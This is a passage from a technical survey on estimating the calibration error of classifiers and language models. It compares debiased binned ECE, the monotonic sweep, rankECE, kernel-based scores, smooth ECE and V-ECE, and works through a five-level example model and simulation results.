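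The debiased squared gap can also be computed from pairs of answers, a form that is useful later. Call $Y_i - c$ the residual of answer i. The squared gap before debiasing is the average product of residuals over all pairs of answers in the bin, including each answer paired with itself. Two different answers have independent noise, so the product of their residuals averages $(\pi-c)^2$. A residual multiplied by itself averages more, because its noise is squared. The debiased squared gap leaves out these self-pairs and is exactly the average product over all pairs of different answers.

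If confidences vary within a bin, the formula subtracts slightly too much for a calibrated model. The excess is the variance of the confidences divided by $n_b$, which is tiny in narrow bins. In wide bins, an evaluator can avoid it by instead subtracting the sample variance of $Y_i - C_i$, divided by $n_b$.

No such correction can be exact for the absolute gap $|\pi-c|$, which has no unbiased estimator for any number of answers. The expected value of anything computed from the number of right answers in a bin is a polynomial in $\pi$ of degree at most $n_b$, and the absolute gap is not a polynomial because it has a corner at $\pi=c$. The squared gap $(\pi-c)^2$ is a polynomial of degree two, so two answers are enough to estimate it without bias.

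Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate correction for ordinary binned ECE. In each bin, the evaluator draws many simulated accuracies from a normal distribution with mean $a_b$ and variance $a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$, then computes the ECE of each simulated set. The average simulated ECE is higher than the measured ECE, and the evaluator subtracts the difference from the measured ECE. For the five-level model with 500 answers, the measured ECE is 3.8 points and the simulated average is 4.6, so the corrected ECE is 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0 points. With 5,000 answers the correction is negligible.

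The squared estimator showed no miscalibration, but the corrected ECE of 3.0 on 500 answers still looks like real miscalibration. The simulation uses the measured gaps as if they were the true ones. Noise has already enlarged them, and it adds less to large gaps than to small ones, so the correction is too small for a well-calibrated model. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic. In their tests on image classifiers, it came much closer to the ECE of the full dataset than the uncorrected estimate did. The squared estimator is still safer when the model may be close to calibrated.

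### What the correction gains and costs

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a squared error E² to within half its value, using B bins of similar size. Kumar and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of answers proportional to B/E², while the debiased estimator needs one proportional to √B/E². The advantage of debiasing therefore grows with the number of bins. Noise raises every squared gap, so its contributions add up across bins, but the errors left after the subtraction can have either sign and partly cancel.

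Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fits this. They repeatedly drew samples from 7,000 images and compared each estimate with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer with 100 bins. Results were mixed with 10 bins, although the debiased estimator avoided the worst estimates.

The correction improves the estimate only slightly when a model is badly calibrated. Siegert simulated 250 forecasts at a time from a forecaster that used six distinct probabilities, one of them far too high. The true squared error was 0.034. Over 100 trials, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012, about one standard error. But single estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012 with or without the correction, so the correction reduced the mean squared error by only 5%.

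The formula divides zero by zero in bins with a single answer. By the polynomial argument, no other formula would help, because with one answer every expected value is linear in π, while the squared gap is quadratic. The version that Siegert gives keeps the full squared gap for these bins. That can matter when a model outputs percentages, because some values may appear only once. If 93% appears once in 500 answers and that answer is wrong, it adds 0.0017 to the score, more than the five-level model's whole uncorrected average of 0.0015. The evaluator should merge such values with their neighbours before computing the estimate, using a rule that does not depend on which answers were right.

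### Negative estimates

An unbiased estimate of a squared error must sometimes be negative, even though the error itself can't be. When the true error is zero, the estimates average zero, so some must fall below zero to balance those above. For a calibrated model with the same confidences as the five-level model, about three in five estimates are negative, and these tend to be closer to zero than the positive ones.

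A negative estimate means the measured gaps are smaller than noise alone would produce on average. It does not mean the model is calibrated. If the five-level model's measured gaps were its true gaps, its true squared error would be 0.0015, yet the debiased estimate from 500 answers would still be negative about one time in five.

Many evaluators would rather report zero than a negative error, and for a single result this loses little information. The full correction changes all three terms in Murphy's split of the Brier score but not their total, so applying only part of it also leaves the total unchanged. Siegert therefore applies the largest fraction of the correction that keeps every term in its possible range. For the five-level model on 500 answers, that fraction is 86%, which makes the calibration term exactly zero.

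Truncation does more harm when results are averaged over many benchmarks, because positive errors stay in the average while the negative errors that would balance them become zero. Take a calibrated model with the same five confidence levels, tested on many benchmarks of 500 answers each. Its debiased estimates average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0012. After truncation they average about 0.00045, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 2.1 points. Adding benchmarks makes this false result look more precise without reducing it.

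The bias also depends on sample size, so a model tested on many small benchmarks would look worse than an equally calibrated model tested on a few large ones. Taking the square root for each benchmark before averaging causes a similar problem, because the evaluator has to truncate negative estimates first. It is better to publish the signed squared estimates, average those, and truncate or take a root only at the end.

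### Letting the data choose the number of bins

The debiased estimator still requires a choice of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for choosing them automatically, called the monotonic sweep, or ECE-sweep. The rule relies on the assumption that the true calibration curve never falls as confidence rises. Under this assumption, any drop in measured accuracy from one bin to the next must be noise, which means the bins are too small.

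1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin. If it never falls from one bin to the next, divide the answers again with one more bin.
3. Stop at the first number of bins for which accuracy falls somewhere, and go back to the previous number. If two bins already fail, use one.
4. Compute the calibration error with those bins.

The rule stops at the first failure, even if a larger number of bins would have passed. In the last step, Roelofs and colleagues average the squared gaps and take the square root, but the same bins would also work for ordinary ECE.

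The sweep limits noise by avoiding small bins rather than by subtracting it. If tied answers stay together, the finest possible bins for the five-level model are its five levels. Accuracy rises across all of them, so the sweep uses all five and returns 3.9 points, whether there are 500 answers or 5,000. Unlike the debiased estimator, it therefore does not distinguish between these two cases. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator was accordingly less biased than the sweep for calibrated models, though more biased for realistic miscalibrated ones.

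Their argument for a rising calibration curve comes from signal detection theory. With unlimited data, a classifier trained by maximum likelihood should rank cases well enough that its receiver operating characteristic curve is concave, which is equivalent to a calibration curve that never falls. The argument covers probes trained to predict correctness, but not confidence percentages that a model states.

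The sweep can fail badly when confidence predicts accuracy poorly. Suppose a model's stated confidences spread evenly from 50% to 90%, but it is right 70% of the time at every level. Its true calibration error is 10 points. When the sweep tries two bins, both have the same true accuracy, so about half the time the upper bin will have lower measured accuracy by chance and the sweep will fall back to one bin. Mean confidence and accuracy are both about 70% in that bin, so the reported error is close to zero. Evaluators who use the sweep should therefore report how many bins it used.

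### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

Chatterjee and Barber do without bins. Their estimator, rankECE, uses the same fact as the debiased estimator, that the product of two different answers' residuals contains no noise on average, but takes the pairs from answers that are next to each other in confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, computes each residual $R_{(i)} = Y_{(i)} - C_{(i)}$, multiplies each by the next one in the list, and divides the sum by n:

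$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} R_{(i)}\,R_{(i+1)}$$

If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring residuals there tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The products average zero if the model is calibrated. Like the debiased estimator, rankECE estimates a squared error, and the estimate can be negative.

For any model and any sample of at least two answers, the estimator's expected value is never below zero and never above the true squared error, although a single estimate can still be too high by chance. The upper limit holds because, once the confidences are fixed, the expected value of each product is the true gap at one confidence times the true gap at the next, and the product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares.

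The expected shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap between the curve and the diagonal. If the curve never falls, V is at most 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.006 with 500 answers and 0.0006 with 5,000. The bound is too loose to be useful for the sliver model because its V is enormous.

Chatterjee and Barber also show that, for any choice of B bins, the expected value of rankECE is at most 4B/n below the squared binned error and can be far above it. Their example is a curve that jumps between 20 percentage points above and 20 below the diagonal. With 100 full cycles, the true squared error is 0.04, but ten bins average most of it away and leave at most 0.004. With 10,000 answers, rankECE averages at least 0.032. A language model is unlikely to have a curve like this, so for most evaluators the more useful advantage of rankECE is that they don't have to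 choose the number of bins.

In simulations with nine curves, from a straight line to rapid oscillations, the average rankECE quickly approached the true squared error as sample size grew. Using ten bins missed much of the error on the oscillating curves, and using n/20 bins gave an upward bias that larger samples did not remove. The results were similar for four pretrained sentiment classifiers on Amazon and Yelp reviews, with samples of 100 to 10,000. Ten bins worked well for two but not reliably for the other two, while rankECE stayed close to the reference value for all four.

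These comparisons do not show that rankECE improves on the debiased estimator, because the binned estimates in them had no noise correction. The reference value for the sentiment classifiers was itself a debiased binned estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews.

The results are also averages over 100 repetitions, but an evaluator usually has one sample. On a single sample, rankECE is noisy because it uses only about n pairs. Chatterjee and Barber derive its large-sample distribution for a calibrated model. If the model's confidences are continuous and spread like the five-level model's, the standard deviation is about 0.008 on 500 answers and 0.0026 on 5,000. The debiased estimator with five bins uses every pair within each bin, and its standard deviations are about 0.0012 and 0.00012. On 5,000 answers, a squared error of 0.0013 would be easy to detect with the binned estimator but indistinguishable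 from noise with rankECE. However, errors of opposite sign can cancel within each of the five bins.

### Tied confidences

The basic definition of rankECE assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, but stated percentages are often tied. The order of tied answers affects which residuals get multiplied, and the confidences don't determine that order.

Leaving tied answers in the order of the data file can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the file for the five-level model's 500 answers lists the right answers before the wrong ones at each level. Almost every answer then has a neighbour with the same outcome, and rankECE is 0.165, a root-mean-square error of 41 points. A smaller distortion could occur by accident if the file groups questions by topic or difficulty.

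Chatterjee and Barber put tied answers in random order, which preserves the guarantee about the expected value but lets two people get different results from the same data. To prevent this, they also give a formula for the average over all possible orders. For a model with distinct confidence levels k = 1, 2, and so on, it simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_k (n_k - 1)\,D_k + \sum_k (a_k - c_k)(a_{k+1} - c_{k+1})\right],$$

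where $D_k$ is the debiased squared gap at level k, and the second sum runs over adjacent levels. The first sum is almost the debiased estimator, with weights of $n_k-1$ instead of $n_k$. For the five-level model, the formula gives −0.00026 on 500 answers and 0.0013 on 5,000, practically the same as before. Averaging over orders uses all the pairs within each level, so it also removes most of the extra noise.

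The two estimators differ more when a model has many rarely used levels. A level with a single answer contributes nothing to the first sum, but the second sum compares it with the levels on either side. The evaluator doesn't have to merge that level with a neighbour, and the answer's residual is never multiplied by itself.

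## Estimators that use kernels or a learned curve

RankECE compares each answer only with its neighbours in order of confidence. A kernel estimator compares it with all the answers, but gives more weight to those with similar confidence. The kernel is the function that turns a difference in confidence into a weight. It is often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, whose width is called the bandwidth and written σ. To estimate accuracy at 80% confidence with a bandwidth of 5 points, for example, an answer at 79% gets 98% of the full weight, one at 70% gets 14%, and one at 50% gets practically none. The estimated accuracy at confidence c is then a weighted average of outcomes:

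$$\hat a(c) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(c, C_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(c, C_i)}$$

A bin is a crude kernel that gives full weight to answers inside it and none to those outside. A tiny change in confidence can move an answer out of a bin, removing all its weight there, whereas a Gaussian weight would change only slightly.

Lane reviews 82 calibration metrics and groups those that use kernels or fitted curves into one family. The metrics in this family do not all estimate the same quantity, and a wider kernel can raise one kernel score while lowering another.

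### Estimating the curve, then averaging the gaps

The most direct method estimates the calibration curve with a kernel and then averages its distance from the diagonal. *Mix-n-Match* (2020) introduced an estimator of this kind, which needs a numerical integration that becomes infeasible with many classes. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, avoid the integration by averaging over the observed answers:

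$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\bigl|\hat a_{-j}(C_j) - C_j\bigr|$$

The subscript means that answer j is left out of the estimate at its own confidence. If it were included, a very narrow kernel would return the answer's own outcome instead of an accuracy.

An ordinary Gaussian kernel also gives weight to confidences above 100%, which no answer can have. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore use a Beta kernel, which stays between 0 and 1 and narrows towards both ends. With their bandwidth parameter at 0.01, the kernel's standard deviation is about 5 percentage points at 55% confidence and 2 at 95%. A narrower kernel near 100% suits language models, whose confidences often cluster there.

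The kernel estimate provably approaches the true calibration error as data accumulate, if the confidences have a smooth density and the bandwidth shrinks. Stated percentages do not have such a density, because many answers share the same value.

Sampling noise remains even when an answer is left out of its own estimate. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko, 2026) shows that the squared gap at each answer is too large, on average, by the variance of the estimated curve at that point. (Error in the curve's average height adds a bias that can be positive or negative.) A narrower kernel averages fewer answers, which makes this variance larger. In the extreme case, the estimate at each answer is its nearest neighbour's outcome. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences like the five-level model's would then score about 33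 points, the same as with one answer per bin.

Popordanoska and colleagues chose the bandwidth by maximum likelihood, a standard method that finds the width at which the other answers' confidences best predict where each confidence lies. The choice does not depend on whether the answers are right. Zhou and colleagues found that this method picks bandwidths that are much too narrow, especially in large samples. Ties make the problem worse. If 100 answers have exactly 95% confidence, a narrower kernel always predicts them better, so the likelihood has no maximum and the method picks the narrowest bandwidth tried.

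Zhou and colleagues propose Risk Alignment instead. For each answer, they use the estimated curve to predict the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and choose the bandwidth whose predictions best match the observed squared differences. The prediction is the sum of a calibration term and a term for the remaining uncertainty. Noise in the curve raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels on average. For right-or-wrong outcomes, expanding the squares reduces their criterion to

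$$\sum_i (1-2C_i)^2\,\bigl(\hat a_{-i}(C_i) - Y_i\bigr)^2.$$

This is leave-one-out cross-validation with a weight on each answer. It tests how well a curve fitted to all the other answers predicts each outcome. The weight is 0.81 at 95% confidence but only 0.01 at 55%, so the confident answers largely determine the bandwidth.

In samples of 20,000 Amazon reviews, choosing the kernel bandwidth by Risk Alignment instead of maximum likelihood reduced the mean error in a BERT classifier's estimated squared calibration error, summed over classes, from 0.0085 to 0.0038. With 15 equal-width bins, the mean error was 0.0207. This comparison favours Risk Alignment because the reference value was itself a Risk Alignment estimate, made from a larger pool of data. Risk Alignment was also more accurate than maximum likelihood in synthetic tests, which are better evidence because the true calibration error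 was known.

### Smoothing the residuals: smooth ECE

Smoothing outcomes also flattens the calibration curve. With a very wide kernel, the five-level model's estimated accuracy at every confidence is its overall accuracy, 73.6%. The average distance from that flat line to the diagonal is 12.3 points, although no measured gap is larger than 5 points.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid this by smoothing the residuals instead:

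$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t, C_i)\,(Y_i - C_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The kernel is a reflected Gaussian, which folds any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 back into the interval. Smoothing therefore spreads out each residual but preserves its total weight. Where the spread-out residuals overlap, those with the same sign add up and those with opposite signs cancel. Increasing the bandwidth can only increase the cancellation, so it never raises the score.

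The five-level model's gaps are −4, +3, −5, +3 and −4 points, so each gap has the opposite sign to its neighbours. The table shows the score at different bandwidths. Both methods use a Gaussian kernel.

| Bandwidth (points) | Score from smoothed residuals | Score from smoothed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 7.5 |

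A narrow kernel doesn't mix the confidence levels, so it gives the ordinary ECE of 3.8. Smoothing the residuals with a kernel of 7 points or more leaves only the net gap of 1.4, the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. With smoothed outcomes, as the kernel widens, the score first falls because the gaps cancel, then rises because the curve flattens.

Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth automatically by finding the value at which the score equals the bandwidth. Only one such value exists because the score never rises as the bandwidth grows, and repeatedly halving the search range finds it quickly. They call the resulting score smooth ECE. It is 3.1 points for the five-level model.

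This rule comes from two inequalities that relate the score to the distance from calibration (dCE), the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that dCE is at most smECE_σ + σ, so a low score at a wide bandwidth guarantees little. They also prove that smECE_σ is at most (1 + 1/σ) times dCE, so a very narrow bandwidth can turn a small distance into a large score. Setting the score equal to the bandwidth balances the two and gives

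$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{dCE} \;\le\; \text{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\text{dCE}}.$$

These bounds on smooth ECE are loose. The 74/76 model, which gives slightly higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, has a distance from calibration of 0.01, so its smooth ECE could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2. The actual value is 0.055, which indicates the miscalibration more clearly than the 0.005 from ten equal-width bins but is far below the true calibration error of 0.385. Smooth ECE therefore does not estimate the true calibration error, and its values are not directly comparable with ECE.

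### When the gaps should cancel

Cancellation is desirable if the alternating gaps are noise. With 100 answers per level, chance alone could produce the five-level model's pattern. A wide kernel then pools all 500 answers to estimate the net gap, and this estimate is far more precise than an estimate of the gap at any single level.

With 1,000 answers per level, the same pattern is probably real, because every gap is about two or more standard deviations from zero. A score of 1.4 would not show that the model is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 85%. Such a pattern would be odd for token probabilities, but it could arise with stated percentages if a model habitually used certain numbers for certain kinds of question.

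The bandwidth should therefore depend on sample size, but smooth ECE's automatic bandwidth depends only on the observed gaps and the share of answers at each confidence. Smooth ECE is 3.1 points for both samples. A calibrated model with the same confidences would average about 3 points on 500 answers and 1 point on 5,000, so a score of 3.1 is consistent with calibration in the smaller sample but clear evidence of miscalibration in the larger one. Like binned ECE, smooth ECE has a noise floor, which an evaluator can estimate with the same simulation.

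Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves recommend ordinary bins, one per value, for forecasters who use only a few probabilities. Their example is a set of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. The five-level model also uses only a few probabilities, as do many language models that state their confidence as a percentage.

### Multiplying residuals: the kernel calibration error

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, use the kernel to weight pairs of answers. Take two answers at random, multiply their residuals, and multiply the result by the kernel's measure of how similar their confidences are. The squared kernel calibration error is the expected value of this product:

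$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - C)\;k(C, C')\;(Y' - C')\bigr]$$

As in rankECE, two answers from a range where the model is overconfident tend to give a positive product. Two answers from ranges with opposite errors tend to give a negative product, which the kernel weights less the further apart their confidences are. For kernels such as the Gaussian, Widmann and colleagues prove that the kernel calibration error is zero only if the model is calibrated.

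This method does not need to estimate the calibration curve. Like the debiased estimator and rankECE, it multiplies the residuals of two different answers, so that noise cancels on average. The average over all pairs of different answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of the squared error. The debiased estimator uses only pairs within a bin, and rankECE uses only neighbours in the ranking.

Unlike smooth ECE, the unbiased estimate distinguishes between the two samples. With 500 answers from the five-level model, it is −0.00005 for a very narrow kernel and −0.00015 for a very wide one. With 5,000 answers, it is 0.00027 for the narrow kernel and 0.00016 for the wide one.

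These numbers are hard to interpret because kernel calibration error is not an average gap. The square root of 0.00027 is 1.6 points, while the debiased estimator gave 3.6 for the same 5,000 answers. The kernel figure is smaller because it averages over all pairs of answers, and with a narrow kernel the four-fifths of pairs from different levels contribute zero. If the model used more levels with gaps of similar size, the kernel error would be even smaller. Widmann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration errors have no meaningful unit or scale, and recommend using theirs as a test statistic.

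In their experiments they set the bandwidth with the median heuristic, which uses the typical distance between predictions. For the five-level model that would be 10 points, the distance between neighbouring levels. They left the effect of the kernel and its bandwidth to future research. A follow-up, *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022), provides estimators that are faster on very large samples because they do not need every pair.

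### Learning the curve from other answers

An evaluator can also learn the calibration curve with any prediction method and test it on answers that did not help to train it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, divide the answers into five parts. They learn a curve ĝ from four parts, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. For the absolute calibration error, the estimate is

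$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(Y_i - C_i), \qquad s_i = \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(C_i) - C_i\bigr).$$

The sign $s_i$ is −1 where the learned curve runs below the diagonal and +1 where it runs above. Where the model really is overconfident, its residuals average below zero, so multiplying them by −1 gives a positive contribution equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The formula uses only whether the learned curve lies above or below the diagonal. If ĝ(0.95) is 0.94 when the true accuracy is 0.80, the estimate is unaffected, because both lie below 0.95. Errors arise only where the learned curve is on the wrong side of the diagonal or exactly on it, and they always lower the expected estimate. Berta and colleagues show that being on the wrong side lowers it by twice the true gap there, weighted by how many answers are affected. These mistakes are most likely where the true gap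 is small, so the estimate falls only slightly.

Squared error is harder to estimate this way because the learned curve's height also matters. The estimate falls short, in expectation, by the average squared distance between the learned curve and the true one.

On average, the estimate never exceeds the true error, whichever curve the evaluator learns, although a single estimate can be too high by chance. For a calibrated model it averages zero, because signs learned from other answers are unrelated to the noise in the test answers. Ordinary binned ECE uses the same formula but takes the signs from the answers being tested. Each sign then matches its own bin's gap, including the noise, so every bin adds to the score.

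If the learned curve for the five-level model is the accuracy at each level in the training parts, the estimate on 500 answers averages about 2 points over random splits, because the training parts sometimes give the wrong sign. With 5,000 answers they almost never do, and the estimate is 3.8 points. A less flexible curve that runs below the diagonal everywhere would give every answer the sign −1, and the estimate would be the net gap of 1.4 points. The curve's flexibility therefore affects the estimate much as bandwidth does, but too much flexibility no longer inflates the expected score.

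By default, Berta and colleagues fit the curve with temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single parameter, and then correct the result with up to 100 small decision trees. They clip negative final estimates to zero. As with the debiased estimator, an evaluator who averages results over many benchmarks should keep the negative values until after averaging.

The same calculation also separates overconfidence from underconfidence. Summing over only the answers with a sign of −1 gives the overconfidence, and summing over those with a sign of +1 gives the underconfidence. With the correct signs, the five-level model's 3.8 points consist of 2.6 points of overconfidence and 1.2 points of underconfidence. Their difference is the net gap of 1.4 points.

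### Bandwidth as the new bin count

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that kernels replace one arbitrary choice, the bin width, with another, the kernel width. They propose plotting cumulative differences between outcomes and confidences, which requires neither. The table above supports their objection, because an evaluator who could choose any bandwidth could report anything from 1.4 to 3.8 points with smoothed residuals, and more with smoothed outcomes.

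Smooth ECE sets the bandwidth by a rule fixed in advance, so nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. The rule does not make the result uniquely correct. It could equally have set the bandwidth to twice the score. The same kind of inequality would then hold with different constants, and the five-level model would score a little over 2 points instead of 3.1. Fixing the number of bins in advance has the same advantage, but smooth ECE also has no bin boundaries to separate answers.

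Automatic rules for choosing the bandwidth also disagree because they serve different purposes. Risk Alignment chooses the bandwidth that best predicts outcomes, which is sensible for estimating the curve. Błasiok and Nakkiran warn that their bandwidth cannot be chosen just to minimise prediction error, because their score must also keep its relation to the distance from calibration.

V-ECE gives a more principled way to choose between curves. No held-out estimate is too high on average, so the method with the highest average estimate comes closest to the true miscalibration. Berta and colleagues compared methods this way across about 150 classifiers in each of two settings. The comparison is less reliable on a single sample, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be high partly by luck. An evaluator should therefore choose the method on separate data.

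### What the diagrams show

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth reliability diagram draws the estimated calibration curve as a continuous line, which is thicker at confidence levels where the model gives more answers. A shaded region shows how much the line varies across resamples of the data. The diagram uses the bandwidth from smooth ECE but smooths outcomes instead of residuals, because adding smoothed residuals to the diagonal could produce accuracies below 0 or above 1. The area between the line and the diagonal, weighted by the density of answers, is close but not identical to the smooth ECE.

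*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adapts this design for language models. It adds a cross at the model's mean confidence and mean accuracy, and separate histograms of confidence for correct and incorrect answers. The cross shows the net gap, which does not depend on bandwidth. For the five-level model, the cross would be at 75% confidence and 73.6% accuracy. The histograms show discrimination, since they overlap less when confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

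That paper's diagrams use a fixed bandwidth of 5 points. For the five-level model, such a line would show gaps of −2.0, +1.4, −3.3, +1.4 and −4.4 points, so the middle levels would look much better calibrated than they are in the data. The top level would look slightly worse, because the less accurate answers at 85% pull the line down. The line would also pass through 60% and 70% confidence, which the model never gives.

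Binned and smoothed estimators both give low errors for a model whose confidence is calibrated but uninformative. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrate this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* with a trick they call mean replacement. They measured an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that accuracy as its confidence for each of another 40,000. Its ECE and smooth ECE both fell from 9.4 points to 0.18, compared with 2.6 for temperature scaling. Its accuracy did not change, but its Brier score over all classes worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

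They propose calibration-sharpness diagrams to make this visible. These show the kernel estimate of the curve, a density plot of the confidences, and a band around the curve. The band's width at each confidence is the part of the model's loss that miscalibration does not explain. The mean-replacement model has a single spike of density and a wide band.

The band is informative when a model gives probabilities to several options, because the loss then depends on the options it did not choose. With only one confidence per answer and a right-or-wrong outcome, the band adds nothing to the curve. If accuracy at some confidence is a, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome there is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus a(1 − a), so the height of the curve already determines the width of the band. For stated percentages, an evaluator learns more from the two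 histograms.

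## Simulations in which the true error is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true calibration curve, which is unknown for real data, and can therefore check an estimate against the exact calibration error. Researchers can use simulations to measure how large an estimator's errors are in realistic cases, where the proofs often give only their direction or a loose bound.

### Choosing the truth first

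Roelofs and colleagues call their version of this method bias by construction. It has four steps.

1. Choose a distribution of confidences and a calibration curve.
2. Compute the true calibration error from these two, with a formula or by numerical integration.
3. Draw n confidences, make each answer right with the probability that the curve gives, and apply the estimator to the sample.
4. Repeat many times. The average estimate minus the true error is the estimator's bias.

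The five-level model is simple enough that we can calculate this instead of using random draws. The table assumes 100 answers at each level and compares two sets of bins: one bin per level, and the five equal-width bins that merge 0.65 with 0.75 and 0.85 with 0.95. All values are in percentage points.

| True calibration curve | True error | Average ECE, one bin per level | Average ECE, merged bins |
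|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | 0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 points below the diagonal at every level | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gaps of −4, +3, −5, +3 and −4 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

The merged bins are more accurate for the first two curves, because larger bins are less noisy and these curves have no opposite gaps to cancel. For the third curve, the merged bins give an estimate 1.0 point too low, while the separate bins give one 0.8 points too high. Which estimator is better therefore depends on the curve the researcher chooses.

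### Curves fitted to image classifiers

To make their simulations realistic, Roelofs and colleagues fitted curves to the published outputs of ten image classifiers, which covered four types of neural network and three standard image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to each classifier's confidences. For the calibration curve, they fitted several simple formulas and kept the one that best balanced fit and simplicity. They then simulated 1,000 datasets at each sample size and measured errors as root-mean-square gaps, in percentage points.

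They compared seven estimators. Three methods, ordinary binned error, the debiased estimator and the monotonic sweep, were each used with equal-width and equal-mass bins, which gave six estimators. The seventh was the kernel density estimator from *Mix-n-Match*. Binned error and the debiased estimator used 15 bins, while the sweep's procedure determined the number of bins.

Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three methods. The image classifiers' confidences, like those of language models, cluster near the top of the scale. In the distribution fitted to one CIFAR-10 network, about 93% of answers fall in the highest of 15 equal-width bins. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out.

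The sweep with equal-mass bins had the lowest mean absolute bias overall, at 0.347 points, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. Most of its advantage came from small samples. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the errors in the fitted curves. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, for example, the binned error was 23.1 points on the real data and averaged 19.7 in the simulations.

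The order reversed when Roelofs and colleagues kept the realistic confidences but simulated perfect calibration: the debiased estimator had significantly less bias than the sweep. A calibrated model needs very few bins, four or fewer in their example, and the sweep tends to use more. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the model to be.

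The kernel estimator's rank changed even more. It had the least bias of all seven estimators for calibrated models and by far the most for the realistic miscalibrated ones. It had also done well in the synthetic test in *Mix-n-Match*, which assumed differently shaped confidence distributions. An estimator can therefore rank first in one simulation and last in another solely because of the assumed curves.

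The same binned error can also reflect different true errors. In simulations with 200 answers, an average binned error of 12 points could mean a true error of 5 or 8 points, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Even with 5,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model could have a binned error of 2 points instead of 0.

### Choosing a recalibration method

These biases matter most when an evaluator uses the score to make a decision. Roelofs and colleagues considered recalibrating each of the ten classifiers by histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling. They checked whether each estimator would select the method that was best according to curves fitted to the data. Random choice would select the best method for about 3.3 of the ten classifiers on average. Ordinary binned ECE selected it for three, and the sweep selected it for seven.

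Ten classifiers are too few to show which estimator is better. On four of them only one estimator was right, and each time it was the sweep. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight. The reference answers also came from fitted curves that always rise. The sweep assumes this too, so the comparison may favor it.

Binned ECE nevertheless probably understates how much recalibration helps. Noise inflates the score more when a model is well calibrated, so it does not cancel in a before-and-after comparison. With 4 points of noise in a bin, recalibration that removes a true gap of 10 points lowers the average measured gap from 10.0 to 3.2, which understates the improvement by about a third.

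Gruber and Buettner found this sensitivity in real image classifiers. They used test sets of increasing size to estimate how much three recalibration methods improved calibration. The common estimators substantially overstated or understated the improvement, and their errors were larger with less data. Only a measure based on the Brier score was stable. If recalibration never gives two different predictions the same new value, it changes the calibration term of the Brier score but not the resolution term. The fall in the Brier score is then an unbiased estimate of the fall in squared calibration error, and computing it doesn't require bins.

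### How much miscalibration can be detected

An evaluator may only want to know whether a model is miscalibrated at all. To study this, Roelofs and colleagues spread confidences evenly from 0 to 1 and set the true accuracy at confidence c to $c^d$. The model is calibrated when d = 1, and larger values of d make it more overconfident. They fixed each estimator's false positive rate on calibrated models at 5% and measured how often it missed miscalibrated ones.

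The sweep missed fewer calibration errors than ordinary binned ECE, especially with fewer than 10,000 answers. Both scores needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2 points, and with fewer than 500 they reliably detected only errors above 10 points. By this standard, many evaluations of language models are too small to detect moderate miscalibration with either score.

A more focused test can do better than these two scores. The simulated models are overconfident at every level, so their mean confidence exceeds their overall accuracy. Testing that difference alone would detect the 2-point error 80% of the time with about 4,000 answers, and the 10-point error with about 150. But this test misses errors that cancel across confidence levels.

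The limits also depend on where the confidences lie. If they are spread evenly, the noise variance averages about 0.167 per answer, almost exactly the same as for the five-level model. If every confidence were near 95%, the variance would be about 0.05, and the same precision would require less than a third as many answers.

### Less restrictive curves

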